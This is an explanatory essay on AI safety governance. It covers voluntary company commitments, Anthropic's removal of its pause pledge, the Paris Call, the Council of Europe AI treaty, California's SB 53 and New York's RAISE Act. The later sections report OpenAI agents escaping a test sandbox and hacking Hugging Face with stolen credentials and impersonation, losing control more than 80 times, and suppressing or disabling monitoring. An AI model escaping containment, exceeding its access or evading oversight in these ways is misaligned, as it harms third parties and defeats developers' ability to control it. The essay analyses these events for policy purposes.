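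In a November update, the *International AI Safety Report 2025*, an expert review prepared for governments, similarly found that companies had kept earlier voluntary promises inconsistently, and that many frameworks do not explicitly connect a model's abilities to the harm they could cause. Without that connection, a company might find that its model can help with a step in making a biological weapon and still have no stated basis for deciding whether that crosses its threshold.

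Academics, a nonprofit and a panel of experts made these assessments, which are already getting old. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), published in February, still cites the White House study, whose evidence ends in 2024. In the 1960s the U.S. Commission on Civil Rights could compare registration before and after the Voting Rights Act because Congress had given it the job and the staff. If nobody has the job of counting kept and broken AI promises, they will be counted only when someone is interested and can find the money.

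### Anthropic removes its promise to pause

Anthropic published the first version of its safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023, before the Seoul summit. Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* that the policy defined levels of capability and the safeguards each level would require. PC Gamer's *Anthropic ditches its defining safety promise to pause dangerous AI development* quotes the original wording, which required the company to "temporarily pause training of more powerful models" if its models advanced faster than its safeguards.

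On February 24, 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy with a third version without this promise. Firstpost reports that the company confirmed the change to Business Insider and attributed it to "heightened competition" and the lack of effective regulation. Anthropic (2026) said that it had learned a lot in two years about the policy's benefits and shortcomings, and that it wanted to keep what had worked and make its decisions more transparent. Supporters of the change also thought that some of the old requirements had distorted the company's safety work.

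Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) has a chapter of recommendations for the whole industry, a Frontier Safety Roadmap and regular Risk Reports. It also explains how Anthropic will choose outside reviewers for those reports and what access they will get. An appendix covers commitments that depend on what competitors do.

The company has a serious argument. If one developer pauses and its rivals do not, the dangerous models still get built, and the developer that cared most about safety has less influence over them. No single company can solve that problem by making promises about itself. But competition was just as foreseeable in 2023, and a promise to pause matters only when pausing would hurt the company that made it. A promise to pause only if rivals also pause is a different and much weaker commitment.

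Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely consider this a breach, and that some now regard safety commitments by AI companies as worthless. But the policy was voluntary, and Anthropic could amend it without anyone's consent. It at least did so openly, publishing a changelog and an explanation. It would be harder to catch a developer that left its text unchanged but quietly interpreted it more loosely.

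The ease of the change is a bigger problem than the label. Under preclearance, a county had to keep its old voting rule until the federal government approved the new one. Anthropic's new policy took effect the day the company announced it. By July 8 the company had reached *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026).

Anthropic's explanation also supports legislation. If competition without effective regulation makes an expensive safety promise too hard to keep, the promise can last only under a rule that binds competitors too.

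### The Paris Call

On November 9, 2026, French President Emmanuel Macron hosted a meeting that produced the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Prime Minister of Canada's *Joint declaration on Paris call for AI safety and security* (2026) lists six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. A day later, Government.nl's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) listed nine countries, adding Britain, Japan and Sierra Leone, and nine companies, omitting Sakana AI. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, although U.S. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part in the discussions, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call*.

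Parts of the Call are more concrete than the promises of 2023. Developers commit to disclosing their models' known risks and to having a way to shut a model down, even during training or internal use. Governments commit to offering confidential channels for whistleblowers. The signers also agree to publish the non-sensitive results of their evaluations in a standard format, which would have made Wang and colleagues' work much easier.

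Qualifications weaken these commitments considerably. Developers will support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk" and "consistent with existing practices and arrangements", so a company that now admits no outside evaluators could say it is following its existing practice. The signers also promise "strict compliance with rigorous safety standards" that national authorities have established or recognized. This promise adds something only where an authority has endorsed a standard without making it compulsory, since companies already have to comply with standards that are law and have nothing to comply with in countries that have no standard.

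On serious incidents, the signers recognize the value of sharing information and of "exploring whether a cooperation mechanism would help". The Call sets no deadlines and appoints nobody to check whether the signers do what they said. Stanciuc notes that the Call contains no shared limits on risk, and reports that the French AI safety group CeSIA thinks it lacks teeth. The Élysée's *Paris Call for AI safety and security* (2026) includes "verification" among the areas that urgently need results, but the version on the Canadian prime minister's website leaves the word out.

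Wang and colleagues had recommended that future commitments be precise, suit the different kinds of company that sign them, and let the public verify what those companies did, for example through a transparency report after six months. The Call does reasonably well on the second point because it gives governments and developers separate duties. It does poorly on precision, and it sets no date for publishing evaluations.

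More declarations may follow. Libnanews' *Sécurité internationale de l'IA* (2026) reports that Britain wants to take international AI standards to the G20 during its 2027 presidency. On November 30, Prime Minister Andy Burnham's office described the aim as a "Manchester Compact" on human oversight, disclosure of risks and incidents, and independent checks. A week earlier, UN Secretary-General António Guterres called for a global framework within a year, backed by independent oversight, according to Al Jazeera.

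The magazine Business Quarter reported in December that Burnham had indicated international principles should come before a dedicated British AI bill. A principle can reasonably come first, as the Fifteenth Amendment came before the first Enforcement Act, but that gap was only a few months. The risk is that the principles satisfy the demand for action and Parliament never passes the bill.

### A treaty that tells governments to act

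The Council of Europe, a 46-country human rights organization separate from the European Union, opened its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence for signature in September 2024. Unlike the Paris Call, the convention will bind the countries that ratify it once it takes effect. The law-journal note *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* (2024) explains that a framework treaty like this one sets broad commitments and leaves the details to national legislation or other instruments.

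The Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* listed 21 signatories by late October 2026, including the United States, Britain, Canada and Japan. Only the European Union had ratified the convention, a step the Council of Europe (2026) announced that May. The convention takes effect at least three months after five signatories have ratified it, including at least three of the Council's member states. The EU is not a member state, so the convention still needs at least four more ratifications, at least three of them from member states.

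The treaty's principles include human dignity, transparency, oversight and accountability. Under the text published by the Council of Europe (2024), governments must apply them to public authorities and to companies acting on their behalf. For all other companies, each government must "address risks and impacts", but it can either apply the principles or take "other appropriate measures". Javadi writes in *What the Council of Europe's new treaty tells us* that the United States and its non-European allies pushed for this choice, and that the United States might have left the negotiations without it. Norway has said that it will apply the principles to private companies, while Ukraine has chosen other measures.

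The exemptions matter a great deal for frontier models. The treaty does not cover national defense, and governments need not apply it to activities that protect national security. It also generally leaves out research and development on systems not yet available for use, unless the testing itself could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. A developer's training runs and internal experiments would therefore often fall outside it, even though a model could escape its developer's control at that stage. The exemptions partly reflect the treaty's focus, which the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report* (2024) describes as human rights, democracy and the rule of law, so preventing catastrophes was not its main purpose.

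A Conference of the Parties, made up of representatives of the participating governments, will oversee the treaty. Each government must report to it within two years of joining and periodically after that. The Conference can discuss problems, recommend how to interpret the treaty and help governments settle disputes. The treaty gives it no power to inspect a company, impose a fine or order a government to do anything. If two governments disagree about what the treaty requires, they must settle the dispute through negotiation or another peaceful method. Computer Weekly's *UK and others sign first 'binding' treaty on AI and human rights* reports commentators' complaints that the treaty lacks enforcement mechanisms.

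Those complaints are fair about the international level, but Article 26 requires every government to set up or designate an independent domestic body to oversee compliance, with "the necessary powers, expertise and resources". The Fifteenth Amendment's enforcement clause, by contrast, allowed Congress to act but did not require it to. The treaty's requirement is an improvement on that, although no one can compel a government that creates a weak body to strengthen it.

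### Would it have force in the United States?

The United States signed the convention in 2024 but has not ratified it. Ratification alone would probably not give American courts much to enforce. In *Medellín v. Texas* (2008), the Supreme Court held that a treaty is not domestic law unless Congress has passed a statute to implement it, or the treaty conveys an intention to be self-executing and is ratified on those terms.

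The convention's wording strongly suggests that judges could not apply it themselves, as they could the Fifteenth Amendment's prohibition. It requires each government to "adopt or maintain appropriate legislative, administrative or other measures" to put its provisions into effect.

So Congress would very likely have to legislate before anyone could rely on the convention in an American court. The United States might still ratify it without passing new laws. The government could argue from the word "maintain" that existing laws were enough, and the convention would let it decide how far to regulate private companies.

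The European Union, by contrast, already had a detailed statute. When it ratified the convention, it declared that it would apply the convention's principles to private companies through its AI Act of 2024. Like the United States with voting rights, it has both a general commitment and a detailed statute, but it adopted the statute first. Most of the enforcement comes from the statute, and would even if the convention never took effect.

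### What voluntary promises are good for

The most obvious advantage of a voluntary promise is speed. The first companies made theirs to the White House in July 2023, almost a year before the EU adopted the AI Act, which the European Commission had proposed in 2021. Voluntary promises also let companies try different methods and learn from the results. Wang and colleagues add that a company that faces no legal penalties can pursue goals other than minimizing its legal risk. They also note that voluntary standards can apply across countries with very different legal systems. MiniMax, a Chinese company, and Microsoft signed the same text in Seoul, which no national legislature could have arranged.

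The need to learn is a good argument for keeping AI safety commitments voluntary, because nobody knew in 2023 which tests would be useful. Anthropic has revised its policy repeatedly since then, and some of the changes may well have been improvements. A statute that copied the first version might have locked in its mistakes. But a company that can fix its own bad rules can also drop rules it finds inconvenient, and it alone decides which it is doing.

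Voluntary promises can also delay regulation. Wang and colleagues warn that a public commitment can make a company appear to have taken significant action when it has changed nothing. Legislators who believe the company has acted have less reason to regulate it.

The record so far better supports another argument, that voluntary promises give legislators something to copy. Stelling and colleagues observe that new legislation increasingly builds companies' safety frameworks into its reporting requirements. California and New York have passed laws that require large developers to publish such frameworks, and the EU's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI also relies on them. Without the Seoul commitments and the policies that preceded them, legislators would have had to invent such frameworks themselves, probably with less knowledge of how developers work.

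But a statute that only makes a developer follow its own framework leaves the developer to decide what the framework requires. If the text is too vague for a careful reader to tell whether the company has complied, a prosecutor will have trouble showing in court that it hasn't. And if the developer can amend the text, it can change its own legal duty. A law that only required Anthropic to follow its published policy would have required a pause in January 2026 if its safeguards had fallen behind, but would have stopped requiring one on February 24.

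## What can California and New York enforce against AI developers?

Since January 1, 2026, California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) has required the largest AI developers to write, publish and follow a safety framework. New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act will impose similar duties from January 1, 2027. Both laws let officials take a developer to court, unlike the White House and Seoul promises. But when California sued OpenAI in November 2026 over AI agents that had hacked another company, it relied on a general ban on unfair business practices and a nuisance law from 1872.

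### A safety plan the developer writes

SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, was California's second attempt at an AI safety law. *California Continues to Lead on AI with New Legislation and Enforcement Steps* (Cease, Weaver and colleagues, 2025) recounts that Newsom vetoed a bill in 2024 that would have imposed safety and testing obligations, and appointed a working group whose report became the basis of SB 53.

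The law defines a frontier model as a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Most of its duties fall on "large frontier developers", which McGuireWoods (2025) describes as those with more than $500 million in annual revenue, counting affiliates. From 2027, a state department must recommend updates to these definitions every year. The legislature would still have to adopt them, but this is more regular review than the Voting Rights Act's coverage formula received after 1975.

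The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) requires a framework to describe how the developer handles ten subjects. They include how it decides that a model has dangerous abilities, what safeguards it then applies, how it protects model weights, and how it manages the risks of using its own models internally. The law addresses catastrophic risks, meaning a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause more than $1 billion in damage. The model would have to contribute by giving expert help with a weapon of mass destruction, by committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or by escaping its developer's control.

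SB 53 does not specify where a developer should set its danger thresholds or which safeguards it should use. The California State Assembly noted in an analysis of an earlier version that the bill "does not prescribe any particular standards for these plans". The plans are enforceable because a large developer that fails to follow its own framework violates the law.

Suppose a company promises in its framework to test each new model for its ability to help make biological weapons, and to release a model that has this ability only with certain safeguards. If the company releases such a model without them, the Attorney General can sue for a penalty of up to $1 million. He doesn't have to prove that the safeguards were necessary or that anyone was hurt, because the company chose the safeguards itself. But a rival that promised weaker safeguards could release an equally dangerous model without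 violating its own framework.

A developer that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and its reasons within 30 days, but it doesn't need approval. It can also keep some promises out of the framework. In December 2025 Anthropic published a separate compliance framework for SB 53 and kept its Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary document, so its promise to pause may never have been enforceable under that law.

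SB 53 also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, and it bars large developers from misleading the public about whether they are following their frameworks. Without the second rule, a company could satisfy the publication requirement with a document that none of its staff used. The law exempts reasonable statements made in good faith.

### What the state finds out

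A developer must publish a report when it releases a new frontier model, and a large developer's report must summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk. Large developers must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services regular summaries of the risks from using their models internally. Mayer Brown's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements for Developers of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) lists these among the law's main duties, along with the framework and the reporting of "critical safety incidents".

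A developer must report such an incident within 15 days of discovering it, or within 24 hours if it poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury. The report goes to the state and is exempt from public records requests. From 2027, the emergency office will publish anonymized annual summaries.

The state may also hear from employees. SB 53 protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of critical safety incidents. A developer may not retaliate against them for telling the Attorney General, a federal authority or a manager about a violation or a specific and substantial danger to the public. An employee who suffers retaliation can sue. If the employee shows that the disclosure contributed to the retaliation, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have taken the same action without the disclosure.

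That is the only private right of action in SB 53. Only the Attorney General may sue for a penalty under the law, so a person harmed by a model cannot. The statute is explicit about this, whereas judges still disagree about who may sue under Section 2 of the Voting Rights Act.

The penalties are small. A $1 million fine is at most 0.2 percent of annual revenue for any company large enough to face one. Smaller developers of frontier models also have some duties, but the penalty section applies only to large developers.

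### New York adds a regulator

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the RAISE Act on December 19, 2025, on condition that the legislature amend it to resemble California's law more closely, according to Davis Polk. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendment adopted California's $500 million revenue threshold and cut the maximum penalties by 90 percent. The law applies to developers that make frontier models available in New York. It does not cover companies that only use or build on another developer's model, as Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) notes.

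| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|
| In force | January 1, 2026 | January 1, 2027 |
| Models covered | Trained with more than 10²⁶ operations | Same |
| Companies with the most duties | Over $500 million in annual revenue | Same |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger | 72 hours |
| Whistleblower protection | Yes, for safety staff | None in the Act |
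| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations |
| Who enforces it | Attorney General | Attorney General and a new state office |
| Private lawsuits | Only by whistleblowers | None |

New York's legislators, like California's, dropped a requirement for outside audits. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* adds that they cut the whistleblower protection in earlier drafts, so employees in New York must rely on the state's general whistleblower statute.

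New York's main addition is an office in its Department of Financial Services that will administer the law. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (Pozza, Scott and White, 2026) reports that the office can also write regulations. This may let it fill gaps without waiting for the legislature. *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1428* (New York State Legislature) bars large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model in the state unless they have filed a current disclosure statement and paid their share of the office's costs. They must renew the statement every two years, or sooner if the information changes materially.

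This is a filing requirement, so a developer doesn't have to persuade the office that its model is safe. But the office will know which developers it is supposed to oversee and will have money to oversee them. New York also has two enforcers who are chosen separately. Voters elect the Attorney General and the governor appoints the head of the financial department, so one could act if the other lost interest.

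### The first alleged breach

About five weeks after SB 53 took effect, a watchdog group, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of violating it. OpenAI had just released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model. Fortune (2026) reported that OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it was the first model to reach the "high" risk category for cybersecurity under the company's safety framework. The Midas Project alleged that the framework required safeguards at that level to prevent a model from deceiving its developers or sabotaging their work, and that OpenAI had released GPT-5.3-Codex without those safeguards.

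OpenAI said it was "confident in our compliance with frontier safety laws, including SB 53." It argued that the framework required those safeguards only if a model could also work independently for long periods. It did not believe GPT-5.3-Codex had shown that ability. It acknowledged that the wording was ambiguous.

California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, could have investigated, but his office would neither confirm nor deny that he was doing so. He sued OpenAI nine months later, but over different events.

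The law worked to the extent that OpenAI had to publish both its framework and its safety report, which let an outside group, the Midas Project, compare them and make its accusation. The dispute was then about the meaning of a passage that OpenAI had written. Courts interpreting contracts often read an ambiguous term against the party that drafted it. SB 53 contains no such rule, so a developer may benefit from its own unclear writing.

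According to one description quoted in Fortune, the law allows for a company adopting any safety plan it likes and changing it as needed, "but not violating or lying about it." If even this minimal requirement is hard to enforce when the plan is vague, the state needs either clearer frameworks or another law to use.

### A hack outside the reporting rule

In July 2026 OpenAI was testing how well some experimental models could hack. It had switched off the safety filters that normally stop its models from carrying out cyberattacks. AI agents running on the models escaped the test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. California says that hundreds of agents took part and that the attack lasted about two and a half days. OpenAI announced the incident on July 21, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face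 hack* (Boone, 2026).

SB 53 probably did not require OpenAI to report the hack. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* explains that the duty covers only incidents that kill or injure someone or cause catastrophic harm, and that the law excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. There is no indication that the hack injured anyone or did a billion dollars' worth of damage.

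The statute is slightly broader than KQED suggests. Even if nobody is hurt, a developer must also report a model that deceives the developer to get around its controls or monitoring, if this shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. The exception for evaluations covers only those designed to bring out that deceptive behavior, and OpenAI had designed this one to measure hacking. So the state might have had an argument if the agents had deceived OpenAI as well as attacking Hugging Face. A later discovery looks closer to this category, since OpenAI reported in October that agents it was using internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts and disable monitoring.

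Still, a law meant to warn the state about AI systems escaping control should not need such a close reading to cover agents that escaped and attacked another company. The legislature tied most of the definition to the harm an incident caused. That spares developers from reporting every odd laboratory result, but it leaves out near misses, which are often the best warning of a worse accident. New York's 72-hour deadline applies only to events that meet that state's definition of an incident.

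State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told KQED that he still considered it a strong law but did not think the work was finished.

### California v. OpenAI

On November 16, 2026, California Attorney General Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group, the company's for-profit arm, in San Francisco. The *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* calls the hack "entirely foreseeable". Bonta alleges that OpenAI knew its models were dangerous, removed their safeguards during experiments and put them in a test environment with known weaknesses and poor oversight. He also alleges that the company ignored or missed signs in the weeks before the hack that agents had already escaped, and that it learned of the hack only days later, when Hugging Face told it.

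According to the complaint, this was one of many such events. Bonta writes that OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. He accuses the company of obstructing his investigation by answering subpoenas with public information, "self-serving blog posts" and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. No court has yet ruled on these allegations.

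In a statement quoted in *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026), OpenAI replied that it had made "an extensive and transparent effort" to deal with the problem since July. The company said it had published a technical report, commissioned a separate independent report, notified affected organizations and strengthened its safeguards. It also complained that the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a challenge that every major AI laboratory had identified.

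The state's legal claims come from two old laws. California's Unfair Competition Law, which dates from the 1930s, prohibits unlawful, unfair and fraudulent business practices. The state's Civil Code defines a public nuisance as something harmful that affects "an entire community or neighborhood, or any considerable number of persons", and lets public officials sue to end it. The caption cites both laws but not SB 53. *Vinyas's Shortform* (Vinyas, 2026), a LessWrong forum post that summarizes the complaint's claims, doesn't mention an SB 53 violation either.

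Vinyas divides the unfair-competition claims into three kinds:

- OpenAI allegedly deceived people with misleading statements about how safely it tested its models, and its agents allegedly used deception themselves when they impersonated others and used stolen credentials.
- It allegedly acted unfairly by developing very capable models without safeguards to match.
- It allegedly acted unlawfully by creating a public nuisance, both by interfering with the use of the hacked systems and by putting everyone with an internet-connected device at risk.

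Bonta wants the judge to prohibit the unfair practices and order OpenAI to fix the cause of the nuisance. He also seeks repayment of money the company gained through unfair competition, the surrender of profits, legal fees, and a penalty of $2,500 for each violation by each defendant. If the court counted each of 80 incidents as one violation by both defendants, the penalties would total $400,000. Counting misleading statements, or the people who received them, could produce a far larger total. Either way, an order that changed how OpenAI tests its models would probably matter more than the fines.

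### Why use the older laws?

SB 53 seems well suited to part of this case. Bonta alleges that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". If those policies were in its published framework, each breach could cost OpenAI up to $1 million, 400 times the penalty under the Unfair Competition Law.

Bonta may have had several reasons not to rely on SB 53. The relevant promises may have been in documents other than the framework, or the framework may have been too general to prove a breach. SB 53 provides for fines but, unlike the older laws, doesn't itself authorize a judge to order safer testing. It also expressly adds to a developer's other legal duties without replacing them, so Bonta did not have to use it just because it is about AI.

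A ban on unfair practices, such as the one passed in 1872, can cover conduct that legislators did not foresee. It does not have to define an AI agent or list the incidents that a company must report. In *Reese*, by contrast, prosecutors lost because two sections of a statute did not mention race.

Both laws are so broad that OpenAI could not have looked up in either one how secure a test environment must be. A judge would have to decide that afterward, and judges have disagreed about how far nuisance law should go. In 2017, a California appeals court held three companies responsible for a public nuisance because they had promoted lead paint for home use many years earlier. In 2021, Oklahoma's highest court refused to apply that state's nuisance law to opioid marketing, partly because it thought legislators should make such policy.

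The nuisance claim could be especially difficult. Bonta must persuade a judge that OpenAI's testing threatens a considerable number of people now. Hugging Face is one company, and although the complaint describes attacks on other systems, much of the public danger it alleges has not yet happened. The evidence Bonta says OpenAI withheld could be important.

The deception claim has a firmer basis, because a court can compare what OpenAI told the public with what it was doing. But deception law covers only what a company communicates, so a developer could reduce its risk of liability by promising less. SB 53 helps prevent this by requiring large developers to publish their safety practices. Those publications can then be evidence in a deception case, even one that doesn't allege a violation of SB 53.

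OpenAI's complaint that the state singled it out has some merit, because any order would bind OpenAI and leave its competitors free to continue. Anthropic described the same problem when it dropped its promise to pause. But a practice can be unlawful even if it is widespread, and enforcement has to start with some company.

Enforcement requires staff. In late 2025 Bonta announced that he would hire an AI expert and "investigative technologists", as Cease and colleagues reported. The complaint lists eight lawyers besides Bonta, and it followed subpoenas and months of investigation. Enforcement also depends on who holds the office, since a different Attorney General with the same statutes might have done nothing.

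Even if an official is willing to sue, the case may take too long. Garrett Baker, replying to Vinyas, doubted that it would have any effect in time unless the state sought a preliminary injunction, an order that applies while a case is pending. In the meantime, OpenAI can keep developing its models, much as registrars could keep rejecting applicants while the Justice Department litigated in Dallas County.

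### Other states and private plaintiffs

States other than California also acted against OpenAI. Florida sued the company and Altman in June 2026, before the hack, over harm to consumers. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes a group of 15 states that demanded answers about the July incident. In October, eight states sued the company, mainly over ChatGPT's effects on users. According to Vinyas, the demands in the state suits range from disclosure of incidents to a halt in developing new models until outsiders have verified the safeguards.

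Private groups can also sue under the Unfair Competition Law. Four days before Bonta sued, four nonprofits filed the Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) against Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The nonprofits allege that the companies are knowingly developing systems they cannot reliably control, and quote the companies' leaders on the danger. According to LAist's *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026), the nonprofits want the court to halt further development.

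This suit addresses OpenAI's objection about being singled out, because it also covers the company's main American rivals. But since 2004 a private plaintiff under this law has had to show that it lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging, which is hard for a group worried about a future catastrophe. Even if the nonprofits can show such a loss, a judge may hesitate to stop a whole industry's research under a law that doesn't mention AI. Private plaintiffs also cannot collect the $2,500 penalties.

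The nonprofits provide a partial safeguard against an Attorney General who won't act, but SB 53 and the RAISE Act provide none, because neither lets members of the public enforce a developer's framework.

### Washington tries to override the states

Federal officials have tried to limit state AI laws since before SB 53 existed. In May 2025 the House of Representatives passed a budget bill that included a ten-year ban on enforcing many such laws. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban that July.

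On December 11, 2025, President Donald Trump tried another approach, an executive order against state AI laws. It told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge these laws in court, for example on the ground that they unconstitutionally regulate interstate commerce. It also told the Commerce Department to identify burdensome state laws, including any that compel developers to disclose information in violation of the First Amendment. The order threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with such laws, and asked the Federal Communications Commission to consider a national disclosure standard that would override conflicting state ones.

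An executive order cannot repeal a state statute. Trump needs Congress, a court or a federal agency acting within its legal powers to override one. In his order, he asked his advisers to draft legislation for Congress but told them not to propose overriding state laws on certain subjects, including child safety and a state's own use of AI. Frontier safety was not among the exceptions he named.

The states kept acting after the order. Hochul signed the RAISE Act eight days later. In *New York's RAISE Act Is Now Law*, Peltz and Lawrence (2025) told New York businesses to watch the debate over federal preemption, the override of state law by federal law. The legislature completed the amendments in 2026, and California sued OpenAI that November.

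The effect of preemption would depend on how Congress or a court defined the laws it covered. SB 53 and the RAISE Act would be easy to preempt because they specifically regulate AI developers and mostly work by requiring disclosure. Without them, developers would no longer have to follow a published framework or report incidents to these states, and safety staff in California would lose their special protection. Ordinary deception and nuisance laws would be harder to preempt because they apply to every business. Even the 2025 ban on state AI laws that the House passed had an exception for generally applicable laws that treated AI like comparable technology. Without SB 53 and the RAISE Act, an Attorney General could still sue after an accident, but would have less information about what the developer had promised and whether it had kept those promises.

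Preemption need not weaken enforcement if Congress replaces the state laws with rules at least as strong. A federal statute could bind developers nationwide and spare them from complying with several versions of the same rule. California lets its emergency office accept compliance with an equivalent federal incident-reporting rule, and Davis Polk notes that New York's new office will have a similar power. If Congress overrode the state laws without replacing them, enforcement would depend on developers' own promises and on what an Attorney General could prove under older laws.

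## Should binding AI safety duties be written as principles or as detailed rules?

California's laws mostly leave developers, or judges after the fact, to decide what safety requires. A legislature could instead list the required tests and safeguards.

A principle sets a goal, such as "frontier AI systems should be safe and secure", and leaves its application to later judgment. A rule specifies in advance exactly what a developer must do, such as run a particular test before releasing a model. Legal scholars often call principles "standards", which is confusing in this field because engineers use the same word for detailed technical specifications.

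### The cost of deciding in advance

In *Rules Versus Standards*, the best-known economic analysis of this choice, Kaplow (1992) treats it mainly as a question of timing. Lawmakers give a rule its content before anyone acts, while a court or regulator gives a standard its content only afterward, when applying it. Rules usually take more effort to write, but standards take more effort to use, because people have to work out what the law requires of them and a court later has to work it out again.

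The cheaper choice therefore depends on how often the question comes up. Suppose a rule on testing for dangerous abilities costs $10 million to write, because regulators must first find out which tests work, and $10,000 to apply to each case. A standard that requires "adequate testing" costs $1 million to write but $100,000 per case, because experts have to argue each time about what was adequate. The rule costs $9 million more to write but saves $90,000 per case, so it becomes cheaper after 100 cases.

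| Number of cases | Total cost of the rule | Total cost of the standard |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $10.1 million | $2 million |
| 100 | $11 million | $11 million |
| 1,000 | $20 million | $101 million |

Voter registration involves millions of nearly identical decisions, which is a good reason to have rules for it. Only a handful of companies develop frontier models, but each must decide many times during training and testing whether its precautions are good enough. The law ought to guide each of those decisions, so they count as cases along with lawsuits and model releases. The small number of developers is therefore a weaker reason to prefer a standard than it seems.

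Kaplow adds that people are more likely to comply with the law if they can easily find out what it requires. This is a strong argument for rules where the harm could be catastrophic, because a court that decides after a disaster that the testing was inadequate has clarified the law too late to prevent it.

The calculation leaves out obsolescence. If regulators had to write the testing rule five times in five years, at full price each time, this would cost $50 million, and the rule would become cheaper only after about 544 cases. Developers would also be following an outdated rule between revisions, and the table doesn't include the resulting harm.

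The table also omits evasion. It is based on the assumption that cases decided cheaply are decided correctly, but a literacy test that didn't mention race was cheap to apply and still defeated the purpose of the Fifteenth Amendment. A low cost per case is no advantage if a developer can satisfy the rule without making its model safer.

### Principles first, rules later

Schuett, Anderljung and colleagues (2024), in *From Principles to Rules*, propose that governments start with broad principles and make the law more specific as people learn which safety practices work. An early principle might require developers to reduce the risks of frontier AI "to an acceptable level". Regulators and independent third parties would closely watch how developers did this, while governments urgently built up their own expertise.

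They want some duties to be specific from the start. Reporting duties can be written as detailed rules now, because legislators can already list the kinds of information a developer must report about a model. Controls on training data should stay more general for now, because nobody fully understands which risks a dataset can create, and a premature rule could be useless or harmful.

Close oversight is essential to the proposal. Regulators would need powers to investigate and correct bad practices. Before a developer deployed a new system, they might require a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that the system is safe enough. Some regulators might work permanently in the developers' offices. A law that adopted the broad principles without the oversight would be a much weaker policy.

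The recommendation depends on seven assumptions:

- The risks are poorly understood and change quickly.
- Many safety practices are still new.
- Developers are in the best position to invent better ones.
- Developers' incentives differ from the public interest.
- Regulators have limited expertise and information.
- Regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules.
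- Frontier developers can cope with legal uncertainty.

Schuett and colleagues accept that a more rule-heavy approach might be better if some of these assumptions are wrong. For example, good safety measures might already exist and legislators might be able to describe them, or researchers outside the companies might be able to improve them as well as researchers inside could. Legislators might also care more about legal certainty.

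The assumptions about new practices and changing risks are the most convincing. In 2023 nobody could have written a reliable list of tests for AI agents, and a law that specified tests would probably have required developers to spend money on the wrong ones. A broad duty to control risk would still have applied when those agents appeared.

The assumption about incentives gives the proposal less support, as the chapter acknowledges. If developers profit from spending too little on safety, they may interpret a principle in the cheapest way. But they may also look for loopholes in a rule, as Volkswagen did with emissions limits when it installed software that detected tests and reduced a car's pollution only during them. The conflict of interest is therefore a reason for close supervision under either approach, but it doesn't help legislators choose between them.

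Vagueness is a more serious objection to principles. Schuett and colleagues write that principles are harder to enforce, can lead to arbitrary decisions, and can make it unclear who is responsible when something goes wrong. The companies' vague safety frameworks already have some of these problems, and making the frameworks compulsory would not make them clearer.

The proposal also depends heavily on regulators whom it describes as short of expertise. It responds that judging a safety case is easier than writing the rules, and that regulators can consult outside experts. This is partly right. A reviewer who couldn't design a test for an obvious danger can still notice that the developer never ran one. But a misleading result is much harder to notice when the developer chose the test, ran it and controls access to the model.

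American nuclear regulation went in the opposite direction. Regulators began with specific requirements for power plants and moved toward broader principles from the 1990s, because the requirements were burdensome and had not prevented serious accidents such as the one at Three Mile Island. One important difference, Schuett and colleagues point out, is that nuclear technology came out of the military, so the government at first knew more about it than industry did. The example still shows that regulation doesn't naturally become more specific as a technology matures.

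Someone still has to write the detailed rules later, and developers used to a flexible principle will have reasons to resist them. A statute could reduce the risk of delay by setting a date by which the regulator must either replace a principle with specific requirements or publish its reasons for waiting.

### One European duty at three levels

The European Union has a similar arrangement. Its AI Act places extra duties on developers of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", roughly the frontier models. According to the European Commission's *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026), these duties address large-scale harm, including chemical, biological and nuclear incidents, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over AI.

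Article 55 of the Act requires developers to assess and mitigate systemic risks but doesn't specify how much risk may remain. Developers can find more detail in a Code of Practice and in guidelines from the European Commission, the EU's executive body.

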